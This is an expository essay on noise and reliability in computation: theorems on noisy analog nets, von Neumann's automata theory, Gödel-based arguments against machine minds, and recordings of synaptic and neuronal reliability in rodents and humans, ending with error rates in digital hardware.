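Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that a neural net with analog noise can do no more than a finite automaton, however small the noise, even with real-valued weights and unlimited time. The proof assumes that the neurons' outputs stay within a bounded range, that noise shifts them at random after each step, and that the net must give the right answer with a probability that exceeds one half by a fixed margin. Roughly, the result holds because noise spreads each exact state over a range of possible states. Two states that lie close together spread in almost the same way, so the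 net cannot reliably tell them apart later, and a bounded range has room for only finitely many states that the net can tell apart.

The theorem also covers spiking neurons and, unlike most theorems on noisy gates, allows the noise in different neurons to be correlated. It requires the probabilities to vary smoothly, without too many sudden jumps. *On Probabilistic Analog Automata* extends the result to a wider class of random systems under very mild conditions.

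Every real computer is a finite automaton. According to *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021), limiting the length of a Turing machine's tape reduces it to a finite automaton too. By reducing brains to finite automata, noise therefore puts them in the same class as computers and removes an advantage they might have had.

Gaussian noise, which can occasionally push a signal any distance, does more damage than some other kinds. Maass and Sontag's *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* shows that a net with loops and this kind of noise cannot reliably report whether an arbitrarily long sequence began with a 0. Its answer can depend only on the last *r* symbols, where *r* is fixed for each net. At every step, there is at least some chance *c* that noise wipes out the difference between two histories,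 so after *r* steps no more than (1 − *c*)^*r* of the difference is left. If *c* is 0.01, less than 1 per cent remains after 500 steps.

People, however, remember things for decades. The theorem allows this because *c*, which measures the chance that noise upsets the whole net at once, can be extremely small. If the noise in different neurons is independent, this chance shrinks exponentially as neurons are added. If each of 100 neurons lost its trace of the past with probability ½ per step, all of them would do so together about once in 10^30 steps, so a noisy memory with enough redundancy can last longer than a human lifetime.

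Noise in a brain lowers the precision needed to imitate it, since digits far below the noise level have no reliable effect. Digital machines can supply that precision with little extra equipment. *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture by von Neumann, compared them with analog machines, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as currents. An analog machine could easily be accurate to 1 part in 1,000, but 1 in 100,000 was very difficult and 1 in a million was impossible with the technology of the day. A digital machine needed only three, five or six decimal places to reach these levels, and going from 10 places to 11 made it just 10 per cent larger.

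Noise in the brain does not reduce the number of neurons and synapses that an imitation has to include, or reveal the rules they follow. Noise may also be useful to the animal. If a fly escapes by turning at random, a copy that always turns left would be easier to catch. Where small disturbances grow, a copy will soon behave differently from the brain it was made from. But the original brain would also behave differently if it lived the same day twice, so this difference matters for predicting a person's next thought, and much less for matching that person's abilities.

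### Whether a mind can build a greater one

The claim that a mind cannot build a greater one rests on the idea that a builder must contain a complete description of its product and the machinery to make it. But organisms reproduce without becoming simpler, and over long periods they have evolved to be more complex.

Von Neumann resolved this conflict with his model of self-reproduction. The model has a constructor that assembles a machine from loose components, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller. The controller has the constructor build the machine, then has the copier duplicate the description, and then puts the duplicate inside the new machine. Given a description of itself, the three-part machine produces a complete copy, including the description. If the description also covers another device, F, the machine builds F as well. A random change to that part of the description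 alters F but leaves reproduction intact, much like a non-lethal mutation.

A machine can build another machine more complicated than itself. The more complicated machine needs a longer description, but the constructor stays the same. Similarly, in calculation, Turing's universal machine can imitate a machine twice its size if it has that machine's description. Von Neumann concluded that automata below a certain level of complication can build only simpler ones, while those above it can reproduce themselves or even build "higher entities". He called these results very crude steps towards a theory, and he had no exact measure of complication.

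The construction disproves the claim that a builder must always exceed its product. It applies only partly to intelligence, because it assumes the builder is given a description of the product, whereas people who want to build something cleverer than themselves must first find that description.

Von Neumann gave a reason to expect difficulty in describing what a brain does. A triangle with straight sides is easy to define, but a description of everything people recognise as a triangle must also cover triangles with curved sides, with gaps in their outlines, or with only shading to suggest them, and the list has no clear end. Recognising triangles is in turn a tiny part of visual analogy, the ability to see that two things are alike. Von Neumann suspected that the simplest complete description of this ability might be the wiring of the visual brain itself, in which case a designer would gain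 nothing by describing it in words.

The limits of human understanding are a serious obstacle for anyone who tries to write down every rule of intelligence. Evolution produced intelligence without written rules, as organisms varied and those that did well survived. Machine learning also avoids the need to write every rule. It adjusts a network's weights until its answers to many examples improve, and the programmers need not understand the resulting network. They do need to score its answers, but this is often easier than producing them. For example, programmers who would lose to a chess champion have written programs that beat one. Scoring is harder when people cannot judge whether an answer is better than their own, so limited understanding remains an obstacle, though a weaker one, for tasks with no clear test of success.

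Von Neumann also doubted that engineers could build much more complex automata without an advanced theory of them. The largest computers of 1948 had about 20,000 switching elements. Engineers now put tens of billions of transistors on one chip, although no such theory of intelligence exists.

### Arguments that thinking is not computation

A more radical objection is that no program could do what a mind does, however large the computer. The best-known version, in the philosopher John Lucas's *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent set of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic and that a program can list, one can construct a statement G that amounts to "these axioms do not prove G". If the axioms proved G, they would contradict themselves. So they do not prove it, and G is true.

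Lucas argued that a machine that produces mathematical truths is equivalent to a set of axioms, so it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, G. But a mathematician can see that G is true, so Lucas concluded that the mathematician is not that machine. He applied the same reasoning to any other proposed machine.

The main reply is that the mathematician has shown only that G is true *if* the axioms are consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To assert G itself, the mathematician would have to know that the machine never contradicts itself, and nobody could check this for a machine complicated enough to model a person. People also have similar blind spots. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see it is true, but that does not make them more intelligent than Lucas.

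The unreliability of neurons gives a further reply to the argument from Gödel's theorem. The theorem applies to consistent systems, and people contradict themselves. Anyone who argues that the brain is made of error-prone gates can hardly also treat it as a consistent source of mathematical truth. Turing made a related point in 1947, when he said that such theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that makes no claim to be infallible.

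The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument further. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, he argued in 1989 that machines can never emulate some facets of human thinking, and that people need consciousness as well as intelligence to tell truth from falsity. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he considered only what mathematicians accept after correcting their individual mistakes. Suppose an algorithm produces exactly these results, and mathematicians know it is sound, meaning it never produces a falsehood. They would then have to accept its G as well, which the algorithm cannot produce, so he concluded that no such algorithm can exist.

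Mathematicians could still be following an algorithm without knowing what it is or that it is sound. An algorithm that evolved in the brain might well be like that. Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion in 1951, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems in arithmetic that the mind can never solve.

In *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms*, Kirkpatrick (2026) defends a version of the objection. Turing designed his machine to capture what people do when they calculate with pen and paper, but mathematicians also invent new systems of axioms and use them to prove what older systems could not. In 1939, Turing studied what happens when one repeatedly strengthens a system of axioms, for instance by adding the statement that the previous version is consistent, and continues past infinitely many stages. He proved that this process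 settles every true statement of the form "for all *x*, *f*(*x*) = 0", where *f* belongs to a class of easily defined functions. He conjectured that it would also settle a larger class, but Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962.

Feferman's work supports the objection less than it seems to. He also showed that adding a stronger statement at each stage can yield every truth of arithmetic. But no program can always choose the right stages, and there is no evidence that mathematicians can either.

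Kirkpatrick's main example is Kruskal's tree theorem, a result about collections of branching diagrams. He claims that computers use a logic too weak to prove it, whereas mathematicians can prove it in set theory. But a chip's logic does not restrict which axioms its programs can use. Kirkpatrick concedes that a computer can check a proof in set theory, but argues that constructing one is fundamentally different. Yet any program that can check proofs can also find them by generating every string of symbols in order of length and checking each one, so it will eventually reach a proof if one exists. The remaining difference in speed and insight may be very large, but it is not a difference in principle.

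The same goes for Kirkpatrick's point that programmers can spot infinite loops more reliably than software can. People have no general method for spotting them either. A programmer can easily write a program that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. Mathematicians worked for more than 250 years without learning whether such a program would ever stop.

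If thinking is not computation, something in the brain must do what no computer can. Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed in the 1990s that this happens in microtubules, protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. In their theory, parts of the microtubules enter a quantum superposition, a combination of several states, which an effect of gravity then collapses into one. Penrose supposes that no program could compute the outcome. The theory depends on physics beyond ordinary quantum mechanics, because a conventional computer can simulate a quantum computer, though much more slowly. It also requires that the brain can exploit this new physics.

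In *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Max Tegmark (2000) calculated how long quantum superpositions in the brain would last before collisions with nearby ions and molecules destroyed them. He found about 10^-13 seconds for microtubules and 10^-20 seconds for a neuron that is both firing and not firing. Neurons take at least a thousandth of a second to do anything, which is at least 10^10 times as long as a superposition in a microtubule would survive. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński (2002) replied that Tegmark had modelled the wrong kind of superposition, and calculated 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds instead. This is still shorter than a spike, but they suggested ways a cell might prolong it.

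Recent experiments have given the theory some indirect support. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave rats a drug that binds to microtubules and found that the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under anaesthetic gas. The result suggests that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but the drug could act in ways unrelated to quantum effects. In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024) found signs that molecules in microtubules emit ultraviolet light collectively, a quantum effect that survives at room temperature. Neither experiment tested whether microtubules take part in thinking, let alone whether they do something that no program could compute.

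If Lucas or Penrose were right, even a machine with unlimited speed and memory would fall short of the mind, because the mind would have an ability that no amount of computing can supply. They would have to explain how a noisy brain with finitely many distinguishable states could have that ability. A person proves only finitely many theorems in a lifetime, and some program could print them all, so nothing a mathematician writes down could show that the mind exceeds every program.

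### Possible in principle and feasible

Most of the replies above show only what some machine could do with enough time and memory. Blind search for proofs shows how little practical value such a result can have. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives more than 10^93 strings of length 55. Hans-Joachim Bremermann calculated that a computer the size of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth at the limit set by quantum physics, could process only about 10^93 bits. It could not check every string of 55 symbols, and most interesting proofs are far longer.

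Von Neumann thought that a theory of automata would have to account for the number of steps in a calculation and the chance of error at each step. In formal logic, the question is whether a result can be reached in a finite number of steps, however long they take. A real machine has to finish in time, and every extra step is another chance of error. He estimated that a fast computer might need 10^12 operations for a typical problem. Engineers in 1948 considered a telephone relay excellent if it failed once in 10^9 operations, but at that rate the computer would have about 1,000 failures in a single calculation.

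He drew the same distinction for the brain. McCulloch and Pitts had shown that a finite net can produce any behaviour that people can describe completely and unambiguously, but not that the net would be a practical size. Whether a net that imitates the brain would be practical depends on how many operations it would need and how much of each neuron's detail it must include. A machine that achieves the same abilities in a different way may need far fewer operations and far less detail.

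## Recordings of how reliable synapses and neurons are

Synapses fail far more often than the mechanism that generates spikes. At many synapses in the rodent brain, more than half of arriving spikes release no transmitter, whereas a neuron that receives the same varying input twice can repeat its spikes to within a millisecond. Human connections seem to fail much less often than the rodent connections measured first, but this comparison rests on few human recordings, all from surgical patients.

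### Sites, synapses and connections

In a paired recording, an experimenter attaches a fine glass pipette to each of two neurons in a slice of living brain tissue. A current through one pipette makes the first cell fire, and the other pipette records any response in the second cell about a millisecond later. The experimenter repeats this many times, and the failure rate is the share of spikes that produce no response.

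This figure describes a connection, which consists of all the synapses from one neuron onto another. Each synapse has one or more release sites, where a vesicle (a packet of transmitter) can empty into the gap between the neurons. A spike fails to transmit only if no site releases a vesicle. If *N* sites act independently and each releases with probability *p*, the failure rate is (1 − *p*)^*N*. For *p* = 0.3, that is 70 per cent with one site, 17 per cent with five and less than 0.1 per cent with 20. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is for a site, a synapse or a whole connection.

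According to *Dynamic Stochastic Synapses as Computational Units*, synapses between the CA3 and CA1 regions of the hippocampus often have a single release site, while the synapse between a nerve and a muscle has thousands. A spike almost always reaches a healthy muscle, so chemical transmission is not inherently unreliable.

### Failures in rodents

Much of the evidence for unreliable synapses comes from the connections between CA3 and CA1. In *Changes in Reliability of Synaptic Function as a Mechanism for Plasticity* (1994), Stevens and Wang stimulated axons in slices of hippocampus so weakly that only one or a few synapses on the recorded cell became active. At these synapses, more than half of the spikes typically produce no response. Zlokapa and colleagues assume a similar failure rate of one half.

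These failures might instead have happened because the stimulus didn't set off the axon, the spike died out where the axon branches, or the slices were too cold. In later experiments, none of these contributed much. The remaining explanation is that the synapses release transmitter randomly and have little capacity to release it.

Stevens and Wang also found that when repeated stimulation strengthened a synapse, failures became rarer while successful responses stayed about the same size. A synapse's average effect is its release probability times the size of a successful response, so raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the effect. The failure rate therefore depends partly on learning, unlike the fixed error rate of a faulty logic gate.

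Hessler, Shirke and Malinow (1993), in *The probability of transmitter release at a mammalian central synapse*, measured release probability with a drug that blocks a type of receptor only while its channel is open. Each release opens some channels and lets the drug block them, so the response shrinks fastest at the synapses that release most often. If each release blocked half of a synapse's still unblocked channels, then after ten spikes synapses with a release probability of 0.6 would keep about 3 per cent of their original response, and those with 0.1 about 60 per cent. The combined response of the two groups would fall steeply at first and then slowly.

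Hessler and colleagues found two classes of synapse on single CA1 neurons, with release probabilities that differed sixfold. The low-probability synapses still accounted for more than half of all transmission. If each release has the same effect in both classes, the low-probability synapses must outnumber the high-probability ones by more than six to one.

### Connections in the human cortex

Surgeons must sometimes remove healthy-looking cortex to reach deep brain tumours, and with the patient's consent, researchers can keep slices of it alive for recording. In *Human pyramidal to interneuron synapses are mediated by multi-vesicular release*, Molnár, Rózsa and colleagues (2016) compared human and rat connections from pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, to fast-spiking interneurons, which inhibit their neighbours. Calcium triggers neurotransmitter release, so they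 varied the calcium in the fluid around the slices.

| Calcium (millimoles per litre) | Failure rate in humans | Failure rate in rats |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.8% | 62.8% |
| 1.5 | 2.0% | 39.1% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 26.6% |
| 4.0 | 0% | 8.4% |

To explain the difference, they needed the number of release sites, which they worked out from how much the responses varied. If each release adds an amount *q*, the average response is *Npq* and its variance is *Np*(1 − *p*)*q*². Eliminating *p* gives

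variance = *q* × average − average² / *N*.

As calcium raises *p* from near 0 to near 1, the variance rises and then falls, because release is most predictable when *p* is close to either extreme. The curve's initial slope gives *q*, and its width gives *N*. Human connections averaged 20.5 release sites and rat connections 4.7, while *q* did not differ significantly. At a calcium level of 1.5, each site released with a probability of 0.33 in humans and 0.17 in rats.

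These values predict a failure rate of 0.83^4.7, or 42 per cent, for the average rat connection, close to the measured 39 per cent. For the average human connection, they predict only 0.03 per cent. The measured rate is higher, at 2 per cent, probably because connections vary. One with only five sites, about the lowest number in the human sample, would fail 13 per cent of the time. Human connections are more reliable mostly because they have more sites. A connection with the rat's release probability but 20.5 sites would fail about 2 per cent of the time, while one with the human probability but 4.7 sites would fail 15 per cent of the time.

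Both species had about three synapses per connection, but each human synapse had about 6.2 release sites, compared with 1.6 in rats. Electron microscopy supported this, showing an average of 4.2 vesicles docked at the membrane and ready for release in a human synapse, and 1.3 in a rat synapse. A single human site still fails two times out of three, so the connection becomes reliable through redundancy, much as von Neumann's bundles do, but with about 20 copies instead of 20,000.

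Connections between pyramidal cells show a similar contrast. Hunt, Leibner and colleagues (2023), in *Strong and reliable synaptic communication between pyramidal neurons*, found failure rates of 0 per cent in human temporal cortex and 25 per cent in the corresponding mouse area. The human connections were also about three times as strong. A review by Eichler, Kruse and colleagues (2025), *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, describes such human connections as having "virtually no failure rates".

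That description leaves out the calcium level. *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons* (de Kock and Feldmeyer, 2023) includes a table that lists a level of 2.0 for the experiments by Hunt and colleagues. The level in the fluid around the human brain can be as low as 1.2. For the connections that Molnár and colleagues studied, 1.2 falls between the rows with human failure rates of 16 and 2 per cent. Human connections are therefore probably not perfectly reliable in a living brain, though still far more reliable than the rat's at the same calcium level.

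Calcium may also explain some of the disagreement about how strong connections are. The table gives a median response of 1.12 millivolts for the human connections that Hunt and colleagues recorded, but only 0.18 to 0.48 millivolts for those that another laboratory recorded at a calcium level of 1.3. Across all the studies of these cortical layers, the median is 0.48 millivolts in humans and 0.43 in mice. Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, also finds the synaptic properties of pyramidal cells remarkably consistent across mammals. But both laboratories that compared the two species directly found stronger connections in humans, and those comparisons deserve more weight than medians pooled from experiments done under different conditions.

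Some rodent synapses are more reliable than those in CA1. Leipzig University's *Synapses in the cerebral cortex are more reliable* (2025) reports that transmission in the mouse cortex is very reliable even at low calcium levels, because the calcium sensor there responds to lower concentrations than the one in the rear part of the brain. In *Unveiling the Synaptic Function and Structure Using Paired Recordings* (2020), Qi, Yang and colleagues list connections in the rat and mouse cortex where a single synapse releases several vesicles, as in humans, and others where it releases only one. The difference between species therefore depends partly on which connections researchers chose to study.

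### Synapses under repeated use

A synapse that works once may fail when spikes follow each other quickly, because it runs short of vesicles. This temporary weakening is called depression. In *High Bandwidth Synaptic Communication and Frequency Tracking in Human Neocortex*, Testa-Silva, Verhoog and colleagues (2014) made pyramidal cells fire eight times at 30 spikes a second. By the eighth spike, the response had fallen to 38 per cent of its initial size in humans, and to between 30 and 44 per cent in mice. Half a second later, the human response had recovered completely, but the mouse response had recovered to only about 70 per cent.

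Depression wears off roughly exponentially, with a time constant of 144 milliseconds in humans and about 500 in mice. After 300 milliseconds, a human synapse has recovered all but about 12 per cent (e^(−300/144)) of what it lost. Testa-Silva and colleagues calculated that this faster recovery lets a human synapse convey about four times as much information as a mouse synapse at its best firing rate. Tore, Monni and colleagues (*Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, 2026) link this resilience to stores of vesicles that are two to three times larger in one layer of the human cortex than in the rat's.

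### The limits of surgical tissue

All these human synapses came from people with a brain tumour or epilepsy, so Tore and colleagues caution that they may not fully represent healthy tissue. Disease seems unlikely to explain the fast recovery from synaptic depression. Testa-Silva and colleagues recorded 14 connections from tumour patients and 13 from people with epilepsy. If only one disease sped up recovery, the other group's synapses would have recovered as slowly as those of mice, and the overall average could not have been as low as 144 milliseconds.

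Other differences are harder to exclude. Eichler and colleagues mention the patients' age, sex and medical history, and the time needed to bring tissue from the operating theatre to the laboratory. The animals in these comparisons were young, healthy and bred for research, while most of the patients were middle-aged. Molnár and colleagues took their human samples from three lobes of the brain but their rat samples from two specific areas.

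The method may also miss the least reliable connections. De Kock and Feldmeyer point out that very weak connections can escape detection, especially in human neurons, whose long dendrites weaken a signal on its way to the cell body. If an experimenter misses connections that nearly always fail, the measured average failure rate will be too low. De Kock and Feldmeyer count only a handful of studies of human excitatory connections and think it is too early to generalise.

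### How precisely a neuron repeats itself

The mechanism that turns input into spikes could add randomness on top of any from the synapses. Mainen and Sejnowski tested this in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons* (1995). They bypassed the synapses by injecting exactly the same current many times directly into neurons in slices of rat cortex.

When neurons received a constant current, the first spike came at nearly the same moment in every trial, but the timing of later spikes diverged until the trials had little in common. When the current fluctuated much as natural synaptic input does, the same neurons repeated their spike times to within a millisecond.

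Spike timing is more precise under a fluctuating current than a constant one because the timing error depends on how fast the voltage is rising when it reaches the threshold. The error roughly equals the voltage noise divided by the rate of rise. With noise of 0.2 millivolts, a spike can come about 4 milliseconds early or late if the voltage rises by 0.05 millivolts per millisecond, but only 0.2 milliseconds if it rises by 1 millivolt per millisecond. Under constant current, the time of each spike also affects when the next one comes, so the errors add up. A fluctuating current keeps correcting the timing.

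Mainen and Sejnowski concluded that the spike mechanism has little noise. Human neurons may follow fast signals better than mouse neurons do. Testa-Silva and colleagues added a weak oscillating current to a random one and found that the weak current influenced the timing of spikes in human neurons at up to 1,000 cycles a second. Tore and colleagues reported that this influence largely disappeared in mouse neurons above 100 to 200 cycles a second.

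### Irregular firing in the living brain

Neurons in a living animal look much less precise. In *The Highly Irregular Firing of Cortical Cells Is Inconsistent with Temporal Integration of Random EPSPs* (1993), Softky and Koch analysed recordings from the visual cortex of awake monkeys. They measured irregularity by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between spikes divided by their average. It is 0 for perfectly regular firing and 1 for completely random firing, and it was close to 1 for nearly all the neurons.

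This was surprising because a neuron that adds up many inputs should average out their randomness. If it fires after every 100 random inputs, each interval is the sum of 100 random waits, and the coefficient of variation is only 1/√100, or 0.1. Softky and Koch argued that cortical neurons cannot simply be adding up independent inputs over time. They proposed that the neurons might instead respond to inputs that arrive within about a millisecond of each other.

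Shadlen and Newsome offered another explanation in *The Variable Discharge of Cortical Neurons* (1998). If excitation and inhibition nearly cancel, the voltage fluctuates below the threshold and crosses it at irregular times, even though the neuron adds up its inputs. Van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky had already shown, in *Chaos in Neuronal Networks with Balanced Excitatory and Inhibitory Activity* (1996), that a model network with this balance fires irregularly without any random element, so irregular firing does not prove that neurons are faulty.

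Synaptic failures add some irregularity. If a neuron fires at perfectly regular intervals and a synapse passes on each spike with a probability of 0.3, the intervals between releases have a coefficient of variation of √(1 − 0.3), or 0.84. The timing of the signal is therefore almost random at that synapse, though less so once the next neuron has combined many such signals.

### True noise and unmeasured input

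An experimenter can show an animal the same picture repeatedly, but the rest of the brain's activity varies between trials and can change a neuron's response. Suppose a neuron fires an average of 10 spikes per trial with a variance of 10, as it would if the spikes occurred at random. Suppose also that the animal is alert in half the trials and drowsy in the other half, and that the expected number of spikes is 13 when it is alert and 7 when it is drowsy. The change in alertness then accounts for 9 of the 10 units of variance, but an experimenter who did not measure alertness would attribute all 10 to noise.

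In *Spontaneous Behaviors Drive Multidimensional, Brainwide Activity* (2019), Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues recorded more than 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. They found that part of the activity that seemed unrelated to any stimulus reflected what the mouse was doing at the time, including movements of its face.

The strongest evidence for a large amount of true noise comes from experiments on the effects of a single spike. In *Sensitivity to Perturbations In Vivo Implies High Noise and Suggests Rate Coding in Cortex* (2010), London, Roth and colleagues estimated that one extra spike in a neuron of the rat cortex causes about 28 more among the cells it contacts. If it contacts 1,500 cells, each has only about a 2 per cent chance of firing an extra spike. But if each of those 28 spikes had the same effect, the next step would add 784 more. Inhibition limits the total activity,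 but the pattern of spikes soon differs from what it would have been without the extra spike.

London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to any stimulus. That is several times the median response to a spike from one other neuron. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates, because so much noise would disrupt precise patterns of spikes. Their argument is compatible with precise timing where a strong stimulus drives many neurons at once.

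Single spikes can have large effects in human tissue too. Molnár, Oláh and colleagues (2008), in *Complex Events Initiated by Individual Spikes in the Human Cerebral Cortex*, recorded neurons from 58 patients and found that one spike in a pyramidal cell could set off a series of events in the surrounding network. *Human-Specific Cortical Synaptic Connections and Their Plasticity* reviews the recordings and describes connections so strong that a single pyramidal cell can make an interneuron fire, which explains how such a series can begin. A more reliable connection therefore does not necessarily make a network more predictable, because it also passes on accidental spikes more reliably.

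Amplification makes noise hard to distinguish from unmeasured input. A random failure at one synapse can change which neurons fire a moment later, and every other neuron receives those changes as part of its input. The spike mechanism adds little noise and synapses add more, but no one knows how much of the variability in an awake brain ultimately comes from them. Finding out would require recording all of a neuron's thousands of inputs together with its output.

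### Pooling over many synapses

A neuron rarely depends on one synapse. Suppose 1,000 synapses each receive a spike and release transmitter with a probability of 0.3. The average number of releases is 300, and the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 14.5. Although each synapse fails 70 per cent of the time, the total typically varies by only 5 per cent. With 10,000 synapses, it varies by 1.5 per cent.

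Smaller groups also benefit. Eichler and colleagues cite a model in which a human pyramidal cell needs about 134 synapses acting together to fire. At a release probability of 0.3, around 450 spikes would be needed to produce that many releases, and that number would vary by about 7 per cent. This variation matters when the input is close to the threshold, but hardly at all when it is far above or below.

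As in redundant circuits, errors that synapses share do not average out. If the outcomes at any two synapses have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the total is *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*], where *n* is the number of synapses. The second factor grows with *n*, so with enough synapses even a small positive correlation accounts for most of the variance.

| Number of synapses | Variation if independent | Variation if *r* = 0.01 |
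|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.3% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 16.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 15.4% |

With a correlation of 0.01, the variation stays above 15.3 per cent however many synapses are pooled. The random events at separate release sites are probably close to independent, but other influences affect many synapses at once. De Kock and Feldmeyer list several chemicals, including acetylcholine and serotonin, that raise or lower release probabilities and whose levels vary with the time of day and the animal's state. If such a chemical raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.33 at every synapse, 1,000 synapses would release 330 times on average instead of 300, and pooling could not remove this 10 per cent shift.

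Spiking neurons also share variability, but researchers disagree about how much. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome, in *Correlated Neuronal Discharge Rate and Its Implications for Psychophysical Performance* (1994), found an average correlation of 0.12 between nearby neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. At that level, averaging any number of neurons reduces noise no more than averaging about eight independent ones. Ecker, Berens and colleagues reported a correlation of only about 0.01 in *Decorrelated Neuronal Firing in Cortical Microcircuits* (2010), which raises the limit to about 100.

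Shared noise does less harm if the brain compares neurons instead of averaging them. Suppose one group of neurons responds to leftward motion and another to rightward motion. A disturbance that adds five spikes to each group leaves the difference between them unchanged. Noise is harmful when it looks like a real change in the stimulus, as extra activity in the leftward group alone would.

Behaviour gives some idea of how reliable the whole system is. In *Rats and Humans Can Optimally Accumulate Evidence for Decision-Making* (2013), Brunton, Botvinick and Brody played clicks to the left and right ears of rats and people, who had to report which side had more. Because the researchers knew exactly when each click played, they could separate errors in registering a click from errors in remembering the running total. Nearly all the noise came from registering new clicks, and in their best-fitting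 model the memory had none. Unreliable neurons can evidently hold a quantity for the length of a trial without measurable loss.

### Whether the noise is useful

Some researchers think that the brain benefits from part of its noise, possibly through stochastic resonance, in which a detector with a threshold picks up a weak signal best when there is a moderate amount of noise. Without noise, a detector with a threshold of 1 never responds to a signal of 0.8. With random noise whose standard deviation is 0.3, it responds 25 per cent of the time when the signal is present and only 0.04 per cent of the time when it is absent. If the standard deviation rises to 3, these figures become 47 and 37 per cent, so a response is a poor indication that the signal is present.

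Russell, Wilkens and Moss demonstrated the effect in an animal in *Use of Behavioural Stochastic Resonance by Paddle Fish for Feeding* (1999). Paddlefish find plankton by its weak electric signals, and they caught it from further away when the experimenters added a moderate amount of electrical noise to the water. But that noise came from outside the fish, so the experiment does not show that noisy neurons evolved for this purpose. In the example above, lowering the threshold to 0.4 would work better than adding any amount of noise.

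Another proposal is that variable activity represents uncertainty. A brain that judges there is a 70 per cent chance that a shape in the dark is a cat could spend 70 per cent of the time in the pattern of activity for "cat" and the rest in other patterns. This is called sampling, and computer programs also use it to estimate probabilities. In *Spontaneous Cortical Activity Reveals Hallmarks of an Optimal Internal Model of the Environment* (2011), Berkes, Orbán and colleagues found that as ferrets grew up, the activity of their visual cortex in darkness became more like its average activity during natural scenes. One would expect this if the resting brain draws samples from what it has learned about the world.

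Okun, Yger and colleagues questioned this kind of evidence in *Population Rate Dynamics and Multineuron Firing Patterns in Sensory Cortex* (2012). They found that such similarities can arise merely because the neurons' total activity rises and falls in similar ways. Simulated networks with fixed, random connections, which had learned nothing, behaved much the same.

Noise could also help with learning by producing variations to choose from. Sebastian Seung proposed in 2003 that individual synapses might learn this way. In his model, if a reward follows, a synapse that has just released transmitter becomes more likely to release it again, and one that has just failed to release it becomes more likely to fail again. Over many trials, the releases and failures that tend to lead to reward become more common.

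The clearest evidence for useful variability comes from songbirds. Young zebra finches learn their song by trying out many versions of it. Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee, in *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit* (2005), temporarily silenced a brain region called LMAN, and the birds' songs immediately became much more uniform. This variability depends on a particular circuit that feeds into the song system, so the result does not show that synaptic failures elsewhere in the brain serve the same purpose. Those failures may simply save energy.

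Differences between synapses are also evidence that not all noise is useful. Nerves drive muscles through thousands of release sites, and human pyramidal cells have several times as many sites per connection as rat pyramidal cells. Extra sites make transmission more reliable, so they would be hard to explain if failures generally improved the brain's work. But a brain might need randomness in some circuits and reliability in others.

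A direct test would be to remove the failures and see whether the animal does worse. An experimenter would have to make release more reliable while keeping the average response and its recovery the same. Raising the release probability also strengthens the synapse and uses up its vesicles faster, and either change could affect behaviour. Making release more reliable without these changes is easy in a computer model but very difficult in living tissue.

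## Errors and numerical precision in digital hardware and artificial networks

Logic gates on a chip make errors so rarely that computers don't need the massive redundancy that von Neumann devised for unreliable parts. Most of the remaining errors seem to come from a small minority of defective chips. Artificial neural networks, however, can work without much of this exactness. Engineers have trained large language models using mostly 4-bit numbers, with little loss of accuracy.

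### Why a digital gate rarely errs

A digital gate represents 0 and 1 by two voltages, say 0 and 1 volt. It treats any input below about 0.3 volts as 0 and any input above about 0.7 volts as 1. Its transistors connect the output to one of two supply lines, which hold the correct voltages. If noise raises a 0 to 0.1 volts, the next gate still outputs a clean signal, so each gate in effect has its own version of von Neumann's restoring organ.

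An analog circuit passes on noise along with the signal, so errors build up from stage to stage. In a digital circuit, noise has no effect unless it pushes a signal across the 0.3-volt margin at a single stage. With normally distributed noise, this happens about once in 740 operations if the standard deviation is 0.1 volts, once in a billion at 0.05 volts, and once in 10^23 at 0.03 volts. A synapse with one release site has no such margin, because transmission depends on whether a single vesicle opens.

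*DROIDCCT* (2026) tested cryptographic software on Android devices and found that about one RSA signature in 10 billion was wrong, excluding samples that pointed to software bugs. An RSA signature, which proves who sent a message, takes roughly a million multiplications, so this is about one error in 10^16 multiplications. A good telephone relay in 1948 made one error in 10^9 operations. The Android devices also rejected a valid signature about once in 25 million checks, so the error rate depends heavily on the task. Software bugs may still account for some of these errors.

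### Bit flips and faulty chips

Radiation can cause errors even in a chip with no defects. Particles from space, or from radioactive traces in the chip's packaging, release electric charge in the silicon and can flip a stored bit. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate of 50,000 failures per billion hours, or one every 2.3 years, for an unprotected memory of a type common inside processors. If 16,384 chips each contained one such memory, a failure would occur among them about every 73 minutes.

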